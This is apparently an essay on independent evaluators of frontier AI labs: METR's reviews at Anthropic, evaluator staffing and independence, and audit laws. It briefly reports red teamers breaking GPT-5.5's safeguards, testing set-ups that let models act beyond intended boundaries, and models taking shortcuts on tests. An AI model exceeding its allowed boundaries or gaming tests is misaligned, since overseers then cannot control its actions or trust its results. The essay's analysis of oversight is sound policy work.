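Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was the first to pledge to embed outside evaluators, and Altman followed. By October, CNBC reports, Anthropic had announced that it would embed staff from Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture, to test safeguards and assess whether models behave in line with human values. Anthropic is paying for this work itself, although it thinks pooled or government funds should eventually pay for it. It was also discussing pilots with METR and other nonprofits, which planned to use their own money.

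METR had already begun a separate project at Anthropic. Over 11 weeks from August to October, a small team studied whether AI was speeding up the company's research. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that the team examined internal data and interviewed about 15 employees, but did not have unrestricted access to internal systems or unreleased models. Anthropic's Sam McCandlish said in a post reproduced by ETV Bharat that this work was not part of the new commitment. The project therefore shows what access a lab may grant an evaluator, but not whether Anthropic has kept that commitment.

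The project did produce an independent judgement. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR's estimate that the pace of progress had roughly doubled is less certain, because Lorica reports that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks.

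Other evaluators can't fully check these conclusions. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. McCandlish accepted this made METR's work harder to check, but argued the details were commercially sensitive and could help other companies speed up too. The redactions also make METR a weaker store of knowledge. If only a few of its staff may discuss what they saw, METR could lose that knowledge when they leave, just as a lab would.

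Anthropic's terms have varied. Anthropic could have vetoed publication of a lighter review in October, according to Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. It did not veto publication or redact anything. For that review, METR's staff worked only from Anthropic's internal risk report, so they could test the report's reasoning but not look for problems it had left out.

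### Whether there are enough people outside

Staff are now a more obvious shortage than money. CNBC reports that METR had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, compared with contributions of $13.6 million in all of 2024. If each employee costs $500,000 a year, an invented figure that excludes computing, $71 million would pay a staff of 50 for nearly three years. METR has fewer than 50 full-time employees, and many of them do other jobs. Keeping a permanent team of six at each of four labs would take 24 people, about half its staff.

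Evaluators can hire, but experienced people are scarce and the labs want them too. In a passage of Hashim (2026), *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment*, the journalist Celia Ford describes a brain drain of outside experts into AI companies. She reports that an entry-level research economist at Anthropic earns nearly three times as much as a typical American professor of economics, philosophy or political science. Her examples are mostly academics rather than safety evaluators, so they are only indirect evidence of what METR faces. She also says that people who hope to work for a lab may become less willing to criticise it, and this applies to evaluators too.

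A lab could also buy an entire evaluator. TheZvi relays a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire refused. The expertise would have survived a sale, but it would no longer have been independent of OpenAI.

People also move from labs to independent evaluators. Miles Brundage, formerly of OpenAI, now runs AVERI, an organisation that develops ways to audit AI companies. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) says that AVERI began in January 2026 with a framework that had 47 co-authors and defined four levels of assurance. Someone who has worked in a lab knows which records are likely to exist and which questions a company can answer without revealing much. Other auditors might take months to learn this. Nobody has published figures on how many people move in each direction, so it is unclear whether evaluators are gaining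 or losing experience overall.

OpenAI says the protocols for its pilots cover conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods. Cooling-off periods usually delay moves between an assessor and the company it assesses, which can protect independence but also slows the movement of knowledge.

An evaluator that takes no money from labs can still depend on them. METR is funded by donations and takes no fees, but NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* notes that labs give it access and free use of their models. An evaluator may fear losing both if it publishes a harsh report. That fear could affect what its staff write, and losing access would leave them without practice on the newest models.

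### What an outsider can know

Outside experts can be very good at finding failures. The UK AI Security Institute needed only six hours of expert red teaming to find an attack on GPT-5.5's safeguards. OpenAI then changed the safeguards, but Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) points out that the institute could not properly test the final configuration. Without that access, it could not tell whether the changes had worked.

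In the water-plant example, an evaluator from METR would probably be suspicious of a success that took 11 steps. She might well have seen models take shortcuts at three other companies, so she could recognise one that the lab's own staff had never seen. But she wouldn't know that one engineer often leaves files in his test networks, or that the lab had rejected a similar test last year.

An evaluator that keeps returning to the same lab accumulates some of this local knowledge. METR's *Featured Research* lists four pieces of work on Anthropic's safety reports or monitoring between October 2025 and May 2026, and METR published three more in October and November 2026. In May, METR (2026) objected that Anthropic's case for low risk had overlooked how much AI might speed up research before it could do all of it. Six months later, METR reported results from its own study of that acceleration,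 following up on a gap in the lab's argument as a lab hopes its experienced staff will do. OpenAI's Transluce pilot lasts only six weeks, but the two organisations intend to follow it with another of about eight weeks in early 2027. Keeping some of the same people on it would help carry over what they learned.

Outside evaluators can also keep tests that a lab has never seen. MINT Research quotes Google DeepMind staff on an arrangement in which "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts". If a lab doesn't know the questions, it can't train a model specifically to answer them, so these tests may stay useful for longer than the lab's own.

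Yet relying on a few outsiders can spread the same mistake to several labs. OpenAI (2026) disclosed in August that two external testing partners had found incidents in which the partners' own test set-ups let models act beyond the intended boundaries. ITPro reports that misconfigurations by one testing firm, Irregular, led to incidents at Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic. Three in-house teams could each have made a mistake of this kind, but they would have been less likely to make the same one.

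### What the law asks for

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI deals most directly with the competence of evaluators. Companies can sign this voluntary code to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories should use evaluation teams that combine technical expertise with knowledge of the risk they are testing for. This should stop a lab from assigning biological tests to people who don't know biology. But the team would still be qualified if the lab replaced an evaluator who had worked there for ten years with an equally qualified newcomer.

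Illinois's SB 315 will require frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to commission independent compliance audits from January 2028 and to publish summaries, according to MINT Research. A compliance audit checks whether a company has followed its rules. If the rules require a qualified person to review every dangerous-capability test, an auditor can look for evidence that this happened. But the auditor may have no grounds to object to the loss of all the experienced reviewers unless the rules also require experience.

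California's AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors, and a companion law sets up a framework for independent verification organisations. Fathom, a policy nonprofit, proposes that governments license such organisations to test whether AI companies meet safety criteria. CNBC reports that the FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, has a similar provision. A register makes auditors easier to find, but it shows that they are skilled only if the state checks their skills before listing them. Licensing could set a higher standard if the examiners include people who have evaluated AI systems themselves.

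None of these measures appears to require a lab to keep its experienced evaluators, and such a law would be hard to write because employees are free to resign. Audits could still give labs a reason to try to keep them. An auditor may ask why a lab trusted a particular test or dismissed a worrying result, and if everyone who remembers has left, the lab will need a written record of its reasons. A regulator could explicitly require labs to keep such records and to name someone who can explain them.
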